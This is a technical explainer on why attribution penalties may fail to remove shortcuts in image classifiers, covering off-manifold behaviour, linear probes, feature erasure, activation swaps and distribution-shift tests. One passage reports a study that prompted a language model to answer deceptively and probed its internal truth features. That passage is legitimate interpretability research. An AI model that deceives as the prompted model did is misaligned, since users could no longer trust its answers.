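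## What does the penalty leave open for inputs unlike the training data?

Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal in every training example. On a graph of $x_2$ against $x_1$, all the training data lie on a diagonal line. This line is a simple case of a data manifold, the thin region of input space where realistic data lie. A penalty on the attribution to $x_2$ can suppress that attribution at every point on the line while the output still depends on $x_2$ everywhere else.

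Photographs have a similar structure in many more dimensions, because almost every random choice of pixel values looks like noise. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 input values each. By one common measure of spread, the images in a single class vary in only about 10 dimensions.

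### A squared difference

Consider the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + k\,(x_2 - x_1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 2k\,(x_2 - x_1).$$

When $x_1 = x_2$, the squared term is zero, so the output equals $x_1$ and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero. With $k = 1$, the input $(2, 2)$ gives an output of 2. If $x_2$ rises to 5 while $x_1$ stays at 2, the output becomes $2 + 3^2 = 11$. Breaking the correlation with this 3-unit change in $x_2$ raises the output by 9, or by 900 if $k = 100$.

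New test data from the same source also lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is the same for every $k$. The input gradient at every data point is $(1, 0)$, the same as for $f = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Integrated gradients also fail to distinguish these models if the baseline is on the diagonal, because the straight path then stays on the diagonal. The penalty did not affect the smoothstep classifier because the training images had no patch strengths between 0 and 1. Here, even unlimited training data covering every value of $x_2$ would provide no information about $k$.

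Adding one more term shows what the penalty does achieve:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1) + k\,(x_2 - x_1)^2.$$

The labels determine neither $c$ nor $k$. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $c$ on the diagonal, so the penalty pushes $c$ to zero but has no effect on $k$.

Real inputs are rarely exactly equal, which makes the penalty more effective. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ typically differ by 0.1, the gradient is about $0.2k$. With $k = 1$ and a penalty weight of 1,000, that adds about 40 to the loss for each example, so training would reduce $k$. A network whose output is flat near the data and changes only further away would still incur no penalty.

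### Directions that the data do not fix

The labels determine how the output should change along the data manifold, but not how it should change in directions that leave the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that this holds even for an ideal classifier that knows the exact distribution of every class. Its probability for a class is that class's density at the input divided by the sum of all the classes' densities. Away from the manifold every density is zero, so the probability is 0/0, which is undefined.

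Training determines a classifier only along the data manifold, so two classifiers can make the same predictions and have very different attributions. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) constructed such pairs in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*.

Ordinary training can leave the gradients perpendicular to the data manifold at their random initial values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi prove this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) for two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to a hidden unit's weights. If all those inputs lie on the diagonal, the unit's weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ always change by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random initial value.

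Let $p$ be the share of hidden units that are active at an input, and $q$ the share of directions in which the data never vary. With high probability, the part of the gradient in those directions has a length of at least $\sqrt{pq/2}$, which is about 0.35 when both shares are one half. Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller initial weights or weight decay can make the network less sensitive in these directions. An attribution penalty would also change the weights on the masked input, but it stops acting once the gradient for that input is zero at the training examples.

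### Combinations that training lacked

Inputs can lie away from the training data and still be realistic. None of the malignant lesions in the skin-cancer images appear with a patch, but a clinic may well photograph one next to a sticking plaster. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a regular border and −1 for an irregular one, let $x_2$ be the patch strength, and suppose that in training every benign lesion has a regular border and every malignant one an irregular border. A classifier could compute the difference between the benign and malignant logits as

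$$z = 3x_1 + 12\max\!\big(0,\; x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - 1\big).$$

| Border | Patch | In the training data | $z$ | Gradient for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Absent | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Regular | Present | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| Irregular | Absent | Yes | −3 | 0 |
| Irregular | Present | No | 3 | 12 |

The classifier is right on every training image, and the penalty is zero on all of them. Removing the patches from the benign images would not change their logits either. But a patch beside a malignant lesion changes the answer from "malignant" to "benign", which is the error the penalty was meant to prevent.

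This classifier needs only a linear term and one ReLU unit, which is off throughout a neighbourhood of each training image. Ghitu and colleagues propose penalising the largest gradient within some distance of each example, which would detect the dependence if that distance were large enough. Their method searches for the largest gradient by changing only the masked features, so the search leaves the data manifold. From a malignant image without a patch, it would have to raise the patch strength beyond 0.5 to switch the unit on. In the squared-difference model, the largest gradient within a distance $r$ of the diagonal is $2kr$, so even a small neighbourhood would reveal a large $k$.

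The training data does not show that a classifier trained on the skin images would behave like this one. A network might equally well call the malignant lesion with a patch malignant, depending on the architecture, the initial weights and the amount of smoothing. A later section covers tests on data with a changed correlation, which show what trained networks do in practice.

### The objection to unrealistic inputs

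Evaluating a model away from its training data would immediately expose the squared difference. Some statisticians object to such tests because they may use inputs that never occur. They mainly criticize permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error rises. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that shuffling breaks the correlations between features and forces the model to extrapolate. For example, if a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy, the test evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

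Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so the correct importance ranking was known. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance in random forests and neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9. In linear models, the ranking stayed correct.

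A smaller simulation shows why. The target was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but closely correlated with $x_1$. The random forests' output depended almost entirely on $x_1$ within the training data but on both features outside it, because the trees had split on either feature to separate the same points. When neural networks were trained repeatedly on the same data, their outputs differed much more as the inputs moved away from that data.

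The errors can be enormous. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear model with interactions to Boston house prices. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations, the error rose by 0.72. SHAP has the same problem. To explain the price of one \$8,800 house, it used predictions as low as minus a million dollars.

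Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Hooker and Mentch wanted to know which features matter to the process that generated the data, so the forests' behaviour outside the data was a distraction. But the forests do respond to $x_2$ there, so permutation importance describes them correctly. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between being true to the data and being true to the model. Hooker and Mentch also acknowledge that gradients at the observed points can miss a threshold far from the data.

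A test that uses only realistic combinations of inputs can be unable to detect that a model depends on a feature. In the earlier example of two equal inputs, suppose their shared value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares three models that make identical predictions on the data. The second-to-last column gives half the average squared change in the output when a tester replaces $x_2$ with a value from any example. The last column gives the same quantity when the replacement must come from an example with the same $x_1$.

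| Model | Gradient for $x_2$ on the data | Replacement from any example | Replacement given $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 + (x_2 - x_1)^2$ | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The restricted test gives zero even for the model that uses only $x_2$. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the unrestricted index, by contrast, is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. With unlimited data, a zero on the unrestricted index would rule out dependence over all the combinations that shuffling can produce.

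Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, reply to Hooker and his co-authors that understating a feature's importance is as serious as extrapolating. Their example is a model $f = x_1 + x_2$ whose inputs have a strong negative correlation. The output hardly varies over the training data, so a measure that divides up this variation would give both features low importance. But if someone later changes either input on its own, the output will change by the same amount. Zhu and Apley propose adding up small local effects near the data instead. That works for their example, but it would give $x_2$ a score close to zero in the squared-difference model, where the local effects on the diagonal are zero.

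### When dependence away from the data is a defect

Dependence on a feature away from the training data is a defect if the model will receive such inputs, or if somebody could construct them to mislead it. A malignant lesion beside a sticking plaster is clearly one such input. Dependence hardly matters for other inputs, such as the records Borgonovo and colleagues mention of people who finished school before they were born, which only a clerical error could produce. But a combination that looks impossible may only be rare. Some transgender men become pregnant, so a hospital's model may have to handle records of pregnant men, the example Hooker and Mentch use.

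In the squared-difference model, $x_2$ can change the output by at most $kr^2$ when the two inputs differ by no more than $r$. With $k = 1$, this limit is 0.01 for $r = 0.1$ and 9 for $r = 3$. Two sensors that measure the same temperature might stay within 0.1 of each other for years, and the model's dependence on $x_2$ would be harmless until one of them failed.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) argues that a model's behaviour outside the data "may be irrelevant for all practical purposes", and computes Shapley values only from inputs inside a chosen region. The region can be the data manifold or any other set of inputs on which the behaviour matters. In practice, a second model classifies inputs as inside or outside the region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls behaviour off the manifold "extrapolation, not interpretation",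 but adds that somebody must then check the second model.

This check is essential for shortcuts. A model that learned the region from the skin-cancer collection would probably exclude malignant lesions with a patch, because the collection contains no such image. The restricted scores would then omit the one case where the shortcut does harm. A developer has to define the region using knowledge of the clinic as well as the training data.

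### Robustness across the manifold

Training can also make a model less sensitive to changes in directions that the training data don't constrain. Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if noise pointing off the data manifold changes its output much less than noise in all directions does. They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to the model's gradient lying mostly along the manifold.

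Srinivas and colleagues measured how sensitive networks trained on CIFAR-10 were to changes along and across the manifold, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) to estimate its directions. Networks with little or no regularisation were more sensitive across the manifold than along it. As the researchers strengthened a penalty on the whole input gradient, sensitivity across the manifold fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Sensitivity along the manifold fell only under stronger penalties, and accuracy fell with it. They explain that flattening the network along the manifold, where the classes differ, would raise the cross-entropy, but flattening it across the manifold would not. Networks trained with intermediate penalties were accurate, and their gradients resembled the features that people would pick out.

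Off-manifold robustness is different from ignoring a feature. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data, so the data lie on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. The model $f = x_1$ ignores $x_2$, but its gradient $(1, 0)$ is at 45° to the diagonal, so half of the gradient's squared length lies across the manifold. The model $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ has the gradient $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which lies entirely along the diagonal. This model is perfectly off-manifold robust, yet raising $x_2$ alone by 3 raises its output by 1.5.

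Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight only the informative parts of the input, and they define the uninformative parts as those statistically independent of the label. A patch that appears only beside benign lesions is therefore informative by their definition, and the ideal classifier for those training images may use it. Their own test used an irrelevant feature rather than a shortcut. They added a letter "A" to images of digits, and a network trained to resist adversarial examples was relatively much less sensitive to noise on the letter than an ordinary network was.

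Robust training has so far only partly constrained how networks behave on inputs unlike the training data. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Much of that variation probably comes from the starting noise, since the search stopped as soon as the network was confident. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified images varied in fewer dimensions resisted adversarial examples better, but even for the most robust networks, these images varied in far more dimensions than real photographs do.

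## If the feature can still be read from the hidden layers, does it still affect the output?

Not necessarily, as in the earlier network whose second hidden unit encoded the patch but had no effect on the output. Call the two units of such a layer $c$, for the core feature, and $s$, for the shortcut. The head, the part of the network that turns this layer into an output, computes

$$z = 1\cdot c + 0\cdot s .$$

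The stored information still matters, because a later change to the head can bring it back into use.

### Linear probes and their chance level

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a feature from a hidden layer's activations while the network stays fixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with an influential early use of the method. For activations $h$, a probe for the patch computes $w^\top h + b$ and predicts that the patch is present if the result is positive. If the probe is accurate on new images, the patch is linearly decodable from that layer.

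A probe's accuracy means little without a chance level, which is often higher than one might expect. Researchers often use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to test whether a network uses a person's sex as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. In the training sample that Lu and Ji (2026) use in *Association Restoration Test*, about 58% of the people are women, so a probe that always predicted "female" would be right about 58% of the time.

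The chance level is even higher when the feature correlates with the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and 4,555 of the 4,795 training images show the bird on its usual background. If a layer encoded only the type of bird, a probe on such images could still guess the background correctly 95% of the time. Lu and Ji therefore also train probes within each class, where knowing the type of bird doesn't help.

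Probes can also memorise their training examples. A probe with 512 inputs can fit any labels on 512 training examples if their activations are linearly independent, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new examples. That accuracy can mislead too, such as when the same patients appear in the training and test images. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect memorisation. In a version for X-rays, researchers would give each patient a random label, use it for all of that patient's images, and train the probe to predict it. The probe could do well only by recognising patients. If it scored 95% on the real feature and 90% on the random label, the 95% would be weak evidence that the layer encodes the feature.

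Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this comparison and describes a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. Some researchers prefer simple probes, so that success reflects what is in the layer and not what the probe has learned to compute, while others prefer the most expressive probe because a weak one underestimates the information in the layer.

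### A new head can use the shortcut again

Take the layer $(c, s)$ again. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, let $c = y + \varepsilon$ with normal noise of variance 1, and let $s$ be 1 or −1. With head weights $(1, 0)$, the classifier is right 84% of the time, whatever the value of $s$. Now suppose that a developer freezes the hidden layer and retrains only the head, on data where $s$ agrees with the label 95% of the time. The correlation between $s$ and $y$ is then $\rho = 0.9$. The weights with the lowest average squared error are

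$$w_c = \frac{1-\rho^2}{(1-\rho^2) + 1} \approx 0.16, \qquad w_s = \rho\,(1 - w_c) \approx 0.76 .$$

| Head weights | Accuracy on the new data | Accuracy when $s$ misleads | Change in $z$ when $s$ goes from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| (0.16, 0.76) | 95% | 0.01% | 1.51 |

The hidden layer is the same in both rows, so a probe for $s$ gets a perfect score in both, and we can't tell from that score which head the network has.

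Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) ran this kind of experiment on CelebA in *BiasFlow*. The task was to recognise blond hair, with sex as the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. They trained networks in several ways, froze everything except the head, and trained new heads on either the usual biased data or data balanced across the groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where the model does worst) and the accuracy of a linear probe for sex. The penalty in the last two rows pulls together the average activations of men and women within each class.

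| Training of the network | Original head | New head, biased data | New head, balanced data | Probe for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 81.3% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary, with the penalty | 54.6% | 44.6% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| Group DRO, with the penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 84.4% | 72.2% |

Group DRO roughly doubled the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy, but a new head trained on biased data did almost as badly on Group DRO's hidden layer as on the ordinary network's. The penalty made the layer less useful to such a head, although the probe could still decode sex with accuracy well above the 58% that always giving the same answer would score on Lu and Ji's sample. The probe also became up to 13 points less accurate at detecting whether the mouth was open, which is nearly unrelated to sex.

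Deng and colleagues say that neither the new head's failure nor the probe's success shows that Group DRO's original head used sex. The new heads may also have differed in ways unrelated to sex, because those trained on balanced data used a different optimiser.

The ordinary network's 83.3% with a balanced head is consistent with an earlier result. Deng and colleagues credit Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson with showing that retraining the head on balanced data can raise worst-group accuracy without changing the layers below. A network that relies on a shortcut can therefore already contain useful core features.

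Ordinary training can undo a correction even when nobody replaces the head. When Deng and colleagues trained the whole Group DRO network for 30 more epochs on the biased data, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6%. When the original training included the penalty, accuracy still fell from 88.0% to 44.4%. A developer who fine-tunes a corrected model therefore needs to test it again.

### Suppressed features usually stay decodable

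Lu and Ji trained probes on networks corrected by seven different methods. Four of these methods explicitly trained against the shortcut's predictability from the hidden features within each class. The probes nevertheless read the shortcut about as well as in ordinary networks:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Probe accuracy within each class, ordinary network | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
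| Waterbirds | Background | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Sex | 77.6% | 77.4% |
| SpuCoDogs | Indoors or outdoors | 95.1% | 95.2% |

Directly overwriting part of a layer may also change little. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a version of CLIP, a network that represents images and texts in a shared 512-dimensional space. They found the 100 dimensions that best predicted race in a set of face photographs and replaced each with a neutral average, then did the same for sex and age. In each case, a new probe's accuracy on the targeted attribute fell by only about 0.6 percentage points.

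The probe for sex was originally 94.7% accurate. If each of the 512 dimensions carried an equal, independent share of normally distributed evidence, losing 100 would multiply the strength of the evidence by $\sqrt{412/512} \approx 0.90$ and lower the accuracy to about 92.6%. Zhao and colleagues replaced the 100 most informative dimensions, yet the measured accuracy was 94.0%. By this rough calculation, the remaining dimensions must largely have duplicated the information that was removed.

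### What an attribution penalty does to the hidden layers

No published study appears to have probed the hidden layers of networks trained with Ross and colleagues' penalty on input features. Dembinsky and colleagues compared such penalties by accuracy, reliance on the object, and two properties of the heatmaps, but did not probe hidden layers.

The penalty itself does not determine whether the feature stays decodable. Suppose that the patch $x_2$ enters a hidden unit with weight $a$ and the head reads that unit with weight $w$, so that $z = w\,a\,x_2$. A penalty on the logit's gradient is $\lambda (wa)^2$. It is zero if $a = 0$, in which case the unit no longer carries the patch, and also if $w = 0$, in which case the patch remains perfectly decodable. With very small training steps, the penalty lowers both squared weights at the same rate:

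$$\frac{d(w^2)}{dt} = \frac{d(a^2)}{dt} = -4\lambda\, w^2 a^2 .$$

The difference $a^2 - w^2$ therefore stays constant, and the weight that starts smaller goes to zero. From $a = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, training ends near $w = 0$ and $a = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. The difference stays constant even with the cross-entropy added, because the cross-entropy also depends only on the product $wa$. Networks that start with well-developed features and a small new head may therefore tend to keep the patch decodable, at least if weight decay is weak.

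In the closest experiment, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026) penalised the output's sensitivity to a direction in a hidden layer instead of to an input. They used DINOv2, a pretrained image model, and a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted the bird perfectly during training. They defined the background direction as the difference between the model's average activations for the same birds on water and on land.

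When Fel and colleagues penalised the gradient along this direction in the last layer, a detector based on the original direction still had an AUC near 1. When they penalised the gradient multiplied by the activation, even a newly trained nonlinear probe could no longer decode the background. That product is zero if either the gradient or the activation is zero, and training can change both. Both penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to over 90%, so whether the background stayed decodable was a poor indicator of how well the network avoided the shortcut.

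The gradient-only result is the better guide to input penalties, since training cannot change the pixels of the training images. But the location of the penalty also mattered. When Fel and colleagues applied the penalties at an earlier layer, the background could still be decoded from that layer under every penalty, with an AUC of at least 0.98.

### Erasing a direction

Fel and colleagues trace the distinction between encoded and used information to earlier work, including Hermann and Lampinen (2020) and Ravichander and colleagues (2021). *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, separates three claims: that a probe can predict a feature, that the probe tracks the feature when someone changes the input, and that the model uses the signal. Evidence for the second claim rules out some accidental correlations. To show the third, researchers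 have to intervene on the hidden state and observe what the model does.

One such intervention removes the feature from a layer. If a unit vector $u$ is the direction that carries the feature, the edited activation is

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u .$$

In the two-unit example, with $u = (0, 1)$, this sets $s$ to zero. The output stays the same under the head $(1, 0)$ but changes under the head $(0.16, 0.76)$.

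A feature usually occupies several directions, so researchers train a probe, remove the direction it uses, and repeat on what remains until the probes are no better than chance. This procedure is called iterative null-space projection. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers then run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how its behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work found a property's probe accuracy need not match its importance for the task.

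Erasure can also remove information about other features. Zhao and colleagues applied iterative null-space projection to their CLIP data, adding back a neutral average along the removed directions. The table shows how accurately new probes could predict each attribute afterward.

| Edit | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| Ten directions for sex removed | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
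| Ten directions for race removed | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| Ten directions for age removed | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Guessing among equally common categories | 14.3% | 50.0% | 11.1% |

Removing the directions for sex left the information about race and age almost intact, but removing the directions for age also removed most of the information about sex and race. If a classifier's output changed after removing the age directions, nobody could tell which of the three attributes it had been using.

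Erasing a badly estimated background direction can even remove the core feature. Suppose a hidden unit is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the layer carries nothing about the background. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with land. The unit therefore averages 0.70 over water and −0.97 over land. A researcher who used the difference between these averages as the background direction would erase the bird unit. Comparing backgrounds within each type of bird would avoid this error.

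A probe's own weights can also be the wrong direction to remove. Let one hidden unit be $h_1 = s + n$ and another $h_2 = n$, where $n$ is unrelated to the shortcut. The best probe subtracts them, since $h_1 - h_2 = s$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But changing the shortcut moves the activations along $(1, 0)$. Erasing the probe's direction gives

$$h' = \left(n + \tfrac{s}{2},\; n + \tfrac{s}{2}\right).$$

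The output of a head that reads only $h_2$ did not depend on the shortcut before the edit, but does afterwards. Erasing the direction $(1, 0)$ would have removed $s$ without changing the output.

Regularising the probe reduces the problem in this example. If $s$ and $n$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, a penalty of strength 1 on the probe's squared weights turns its direction to $(2, -1)$, and a strength of 10 turns it to $(11, -1)$. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that unregularised probes favour directions that fail under intervention, and recommends choosing the regularisation strength by how well interventions along the probe's direction work. In a related result, Fel and colleagues penalised directions above a frozen DINOv2 and got worst-group accuracy of about 90% with the difference between averages and about 80% with a probe's direction.

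### Removing learned features

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and then remove some of those features. Tiwari and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, after instructing it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in the feature.

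The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked highly on both lists, 13% to 27% of the answers reversed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The gap narrowed when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing the shared features then reversed 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe-only features reversed 8.5%. Many features that the probe relied on thus had little effect on the answers.

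Erasure can also provide evidence that a model does use a shortcut. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) split the last hidden layer of image classifiers into visual concepts and suppressed those that seemed to cause errors. Without retraining, worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA, so the classifiers must have been using information in these concepts. The concepts matched the background well on Waterbirds, but no concept had a correlation above 0.4 with sex on CelebA. The CelebA improvement therefore doesn't show that the classifiers were using sex.

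### Swapping activations between inputs

Erasing a feature can leave the network in a state that no real input produces. Another intervention replaces the feature's value with one from a different input. A researcher runs the network on image A, which has no patch, and image B, which has one. The researcher then copies the component along the patch direction $u$ from B into A,

$$h_{\text{swap}} = h_A + \big(u^\top h_B - u^\top h_A\big)\,u ,$$

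and lets the later layers compute the output. If the prediction for A changes, the later layers respond to that component.

Later layers may, however, respond to a combination of activations that never occurs in real images. Suppose that the hidden unit $h_1$ is 1 with a patch and 0 without, that $h_2$ is 0 for every real image, and that the head computes $z = c + 6h_2$. A real patch has no effect on the output because $z$ does not depend on $h_1$. Image A has the state $(0, 0)$ and image B has $(1, 0)$. If we replace A's component along $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with B's, A's state becomes $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and $z$ rises by 3 because the swap has changed $h_2$, which a real patch never does.

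This direction also looks convincing by other measures. A probe along it detects the patch perfectly. A search for the direction whose swap changes the output most would also find it, because swapping along a direction at angle $\theta$ changes $z$ by $6\cos\theta\sin\theta$, which is largest at 45°. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this kind of illusion in 2023. If the two images differ only in the patch, copying the entire layer reveals the illusion, because the copied state is then $(1, 0)$ and the output does not change.

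Lu and Ji strengthen a feature instead of replacing it. They halve the part of the activations that separates the classes, then estimate the direction in which the shortcut moves the activations within each class. They then triple each image's deviation from its class average along that direction and apply the original head to the result.

The results differed sharply even between networks in which the shortcut was almost equally decodable. In SpuCoDogs, the task is to classify dogs as small or big, and the shortcut is whether the background is indoor or outdoor. The intervention lowered the worst-group accuracy of a Group DRO network by 10.8 points without adding errors in the shortcut's direction. In a network corrected by A-SCRUB, an adapted unlearning method, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 45.8 points and raised the rate of such errors by 44.4 points. Changes along random directions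 never lowered any network's worst-group accuracy by more than 0.6 points.

On CelebA, most of the effect came through the part of the direction that also separates blond from other hair. When Lu and Ji removed that part completely, the average loss fell from 32.2 points to 1.9. Tripling a deviation can produce activations far outside the normal range, so a large loss shows that the head can respond to the shortcut but doesn't show how much it responds on ordinary images.

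### Compensation by other parts of the network

An intervention can also leave the output unchanged even though the network uses the feature, because another component supplies the same information. If a head computes $z = 6\max(h_1, h_2)$ and a patch sets both units to 1, erasing either unit alone does not change $z$, but erasing both lowers it by 6.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, found a possible example in an image classifier with a learned feature for towers. The feature responded to both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches, which Flovik attributes to other features such as steeples and stained glass. It also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which have no obvious connection to towers.

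Later layers can also change their behaviour in response to an edit. When McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. A small effect after one edit is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the feature. Editing several components together can reveal redundancy that editing them one at a time does not.

A network that continues to train can move the information elsewhere. When Fel and colleagues penalised a fixed background direction, DINOv2 learned to encode the background along a new one, so they had to re-estimate the direction repeatedly during training.

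The information can also take a form that linear probes read poorly. Let the background be $b = 1$ for water and $b = -1$ for land, let $r$ be 1 or −1 at random, and let two hidden units be $h_1 = r$ and $h_2 = b\,r$. Both units average zero over water and over land, so erasing the difference between the averages removes nothing. Every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, although one with a well-chosen threshold can still classify three of the four combinations of $b$ and $r$ correctly. But a following layer with two ReLU units can compute

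$$\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2) + \max(0,\, -h_1 - h_2) = |h_1 + h_2| ,$$

which is 2 for water and 0 for land. A linear probe on that layer can then read the background perfectly.

Fel and colleagues continued to train DINOv2 with LEACE, a method that makes a layer's average activations equal for both backgrounds. At the edited layer, a newly trained linear probe had an AUC of 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but a nonlinear probe had an AUC above 0.98. Within the next two layers, linear probes could read the background again. A researcher who erases a feature at one layer therefore needs to probe later layers too, using both linear and nonlinear probes.

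## Do shortcuts survive attribution penalties when the data shift?

Shortcuts often survive attribution penalties, although a penalty can weaken them. Researchers usually check by testing a trained model under a distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data mostly in how the shortcut relates to the label. If patches no longer predict "benign" in the test data and the skin classifier's accuracy falls, the classifier was probably using the patches.

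Dembinsky and colleagues' attribution penalties improved heatmaps far more than accuracy. The team also examined when the penalties helped and which parts of the image the networks still used.

### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

Each image in the dataset shows an item of clothing pasted at a random position on a photograph, and the network has to classify the item into one of ten classes. Dembinsky and colleagues made three versions, each with its own shortcut: a coloured square in the top-left corner, a background category paired with the item's class, or a colour cast over the whole image. In the training images, the shortcut matched the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time.

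The experiment used two test sets of 5,000 images each. The first kept the training correlation between shortcut and class. The second assigned the shortcut at random, so it matched the class only 10% of the time. At the strongest correlation, a network that used only the shortcut would score 95% on the first set and 10% on the second. As the correlation rose, ordinary networks moved towards that pattern, becoming more accurate on the first set and less accurate on the second, especially with patches and colour casts.

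The researchers trained a convolutional network from scratch and also fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of network that had already learned from ImageNet. To the usual loss they added one of four objectives, all of which use a mask of the clothing:

- Sufficiency trains the network to classify the object after a uniform average colour has replaced everything around it.
- Uncertainty trains it to give every class the same probability when the object is covered.
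- Invariance penalises the share of the input gradient that falls outside the object. Despite its name, it does not test whether the output stays the same.
- Alignment rewards a gradient map that matches the mask.

Shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't reduce a penalty on the share of the gradients outside the object, because that share stays the same. But the network can still lower the share by increasing its gradients on the object. Suppose the gradients add up to 6 on the object and 4 outside it, so 40% lies outside. If the total on the object rises to 36, only 10% lies outside, although the output is as sensitive to the surroundings as before.

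Accuracy under shift improved mainly where the shortcut had been strong, because weak shortcuts left little to correct. Sufficiency helped most with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, since covering the surroundings removes those shortcuts and keeps the clothing. It helped less with colour casts, which tint the clothing too. The two attribution objectives compared better with Sufficiency on colour casts, but their gains were still smaller and less consistent than Sufficiency's best gains.

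Accuracy on the first test set often fell as accuracy on the second rose. The drop is not necessarily a failure, because using the shortcut still improves accuracy on the first set.

Even the modest average gains are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues tried five penalty strengths for each objective and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such test set. Stronger penalties would probably not have changed the result much, since even weak ones changed the heatmaps and the effect levelled off as the strength increased.

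Penalties have achieved much more in other settings, such as Heo and colleagues' Decoy-MNIST images.

### Testing the object and the shortcut separately

Accuracy under shift can change for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut, against a plain background. They compared the two accuracies by subtraction:

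$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}} .$$

A negative value means the network does better with the shortcut alone. The shortcut always matched the class in the shortcut-only images, so a network could score up to 100% without any clothing in the image.

Ordinary convolutional networks were more accurate with the patch alone than with the object alone at every correlation strength. With backgrounds and colour casts, they did better on the shortcut only when the correlation was strong. The sufficiency objective most reliably improved accuracy on the object relative to the shortcut, again mainly for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. The attribution objectives did so in some settings, but the changes were smaller and less consistent. The uncertainty objective sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often lowered accuracy on the object alone as well.

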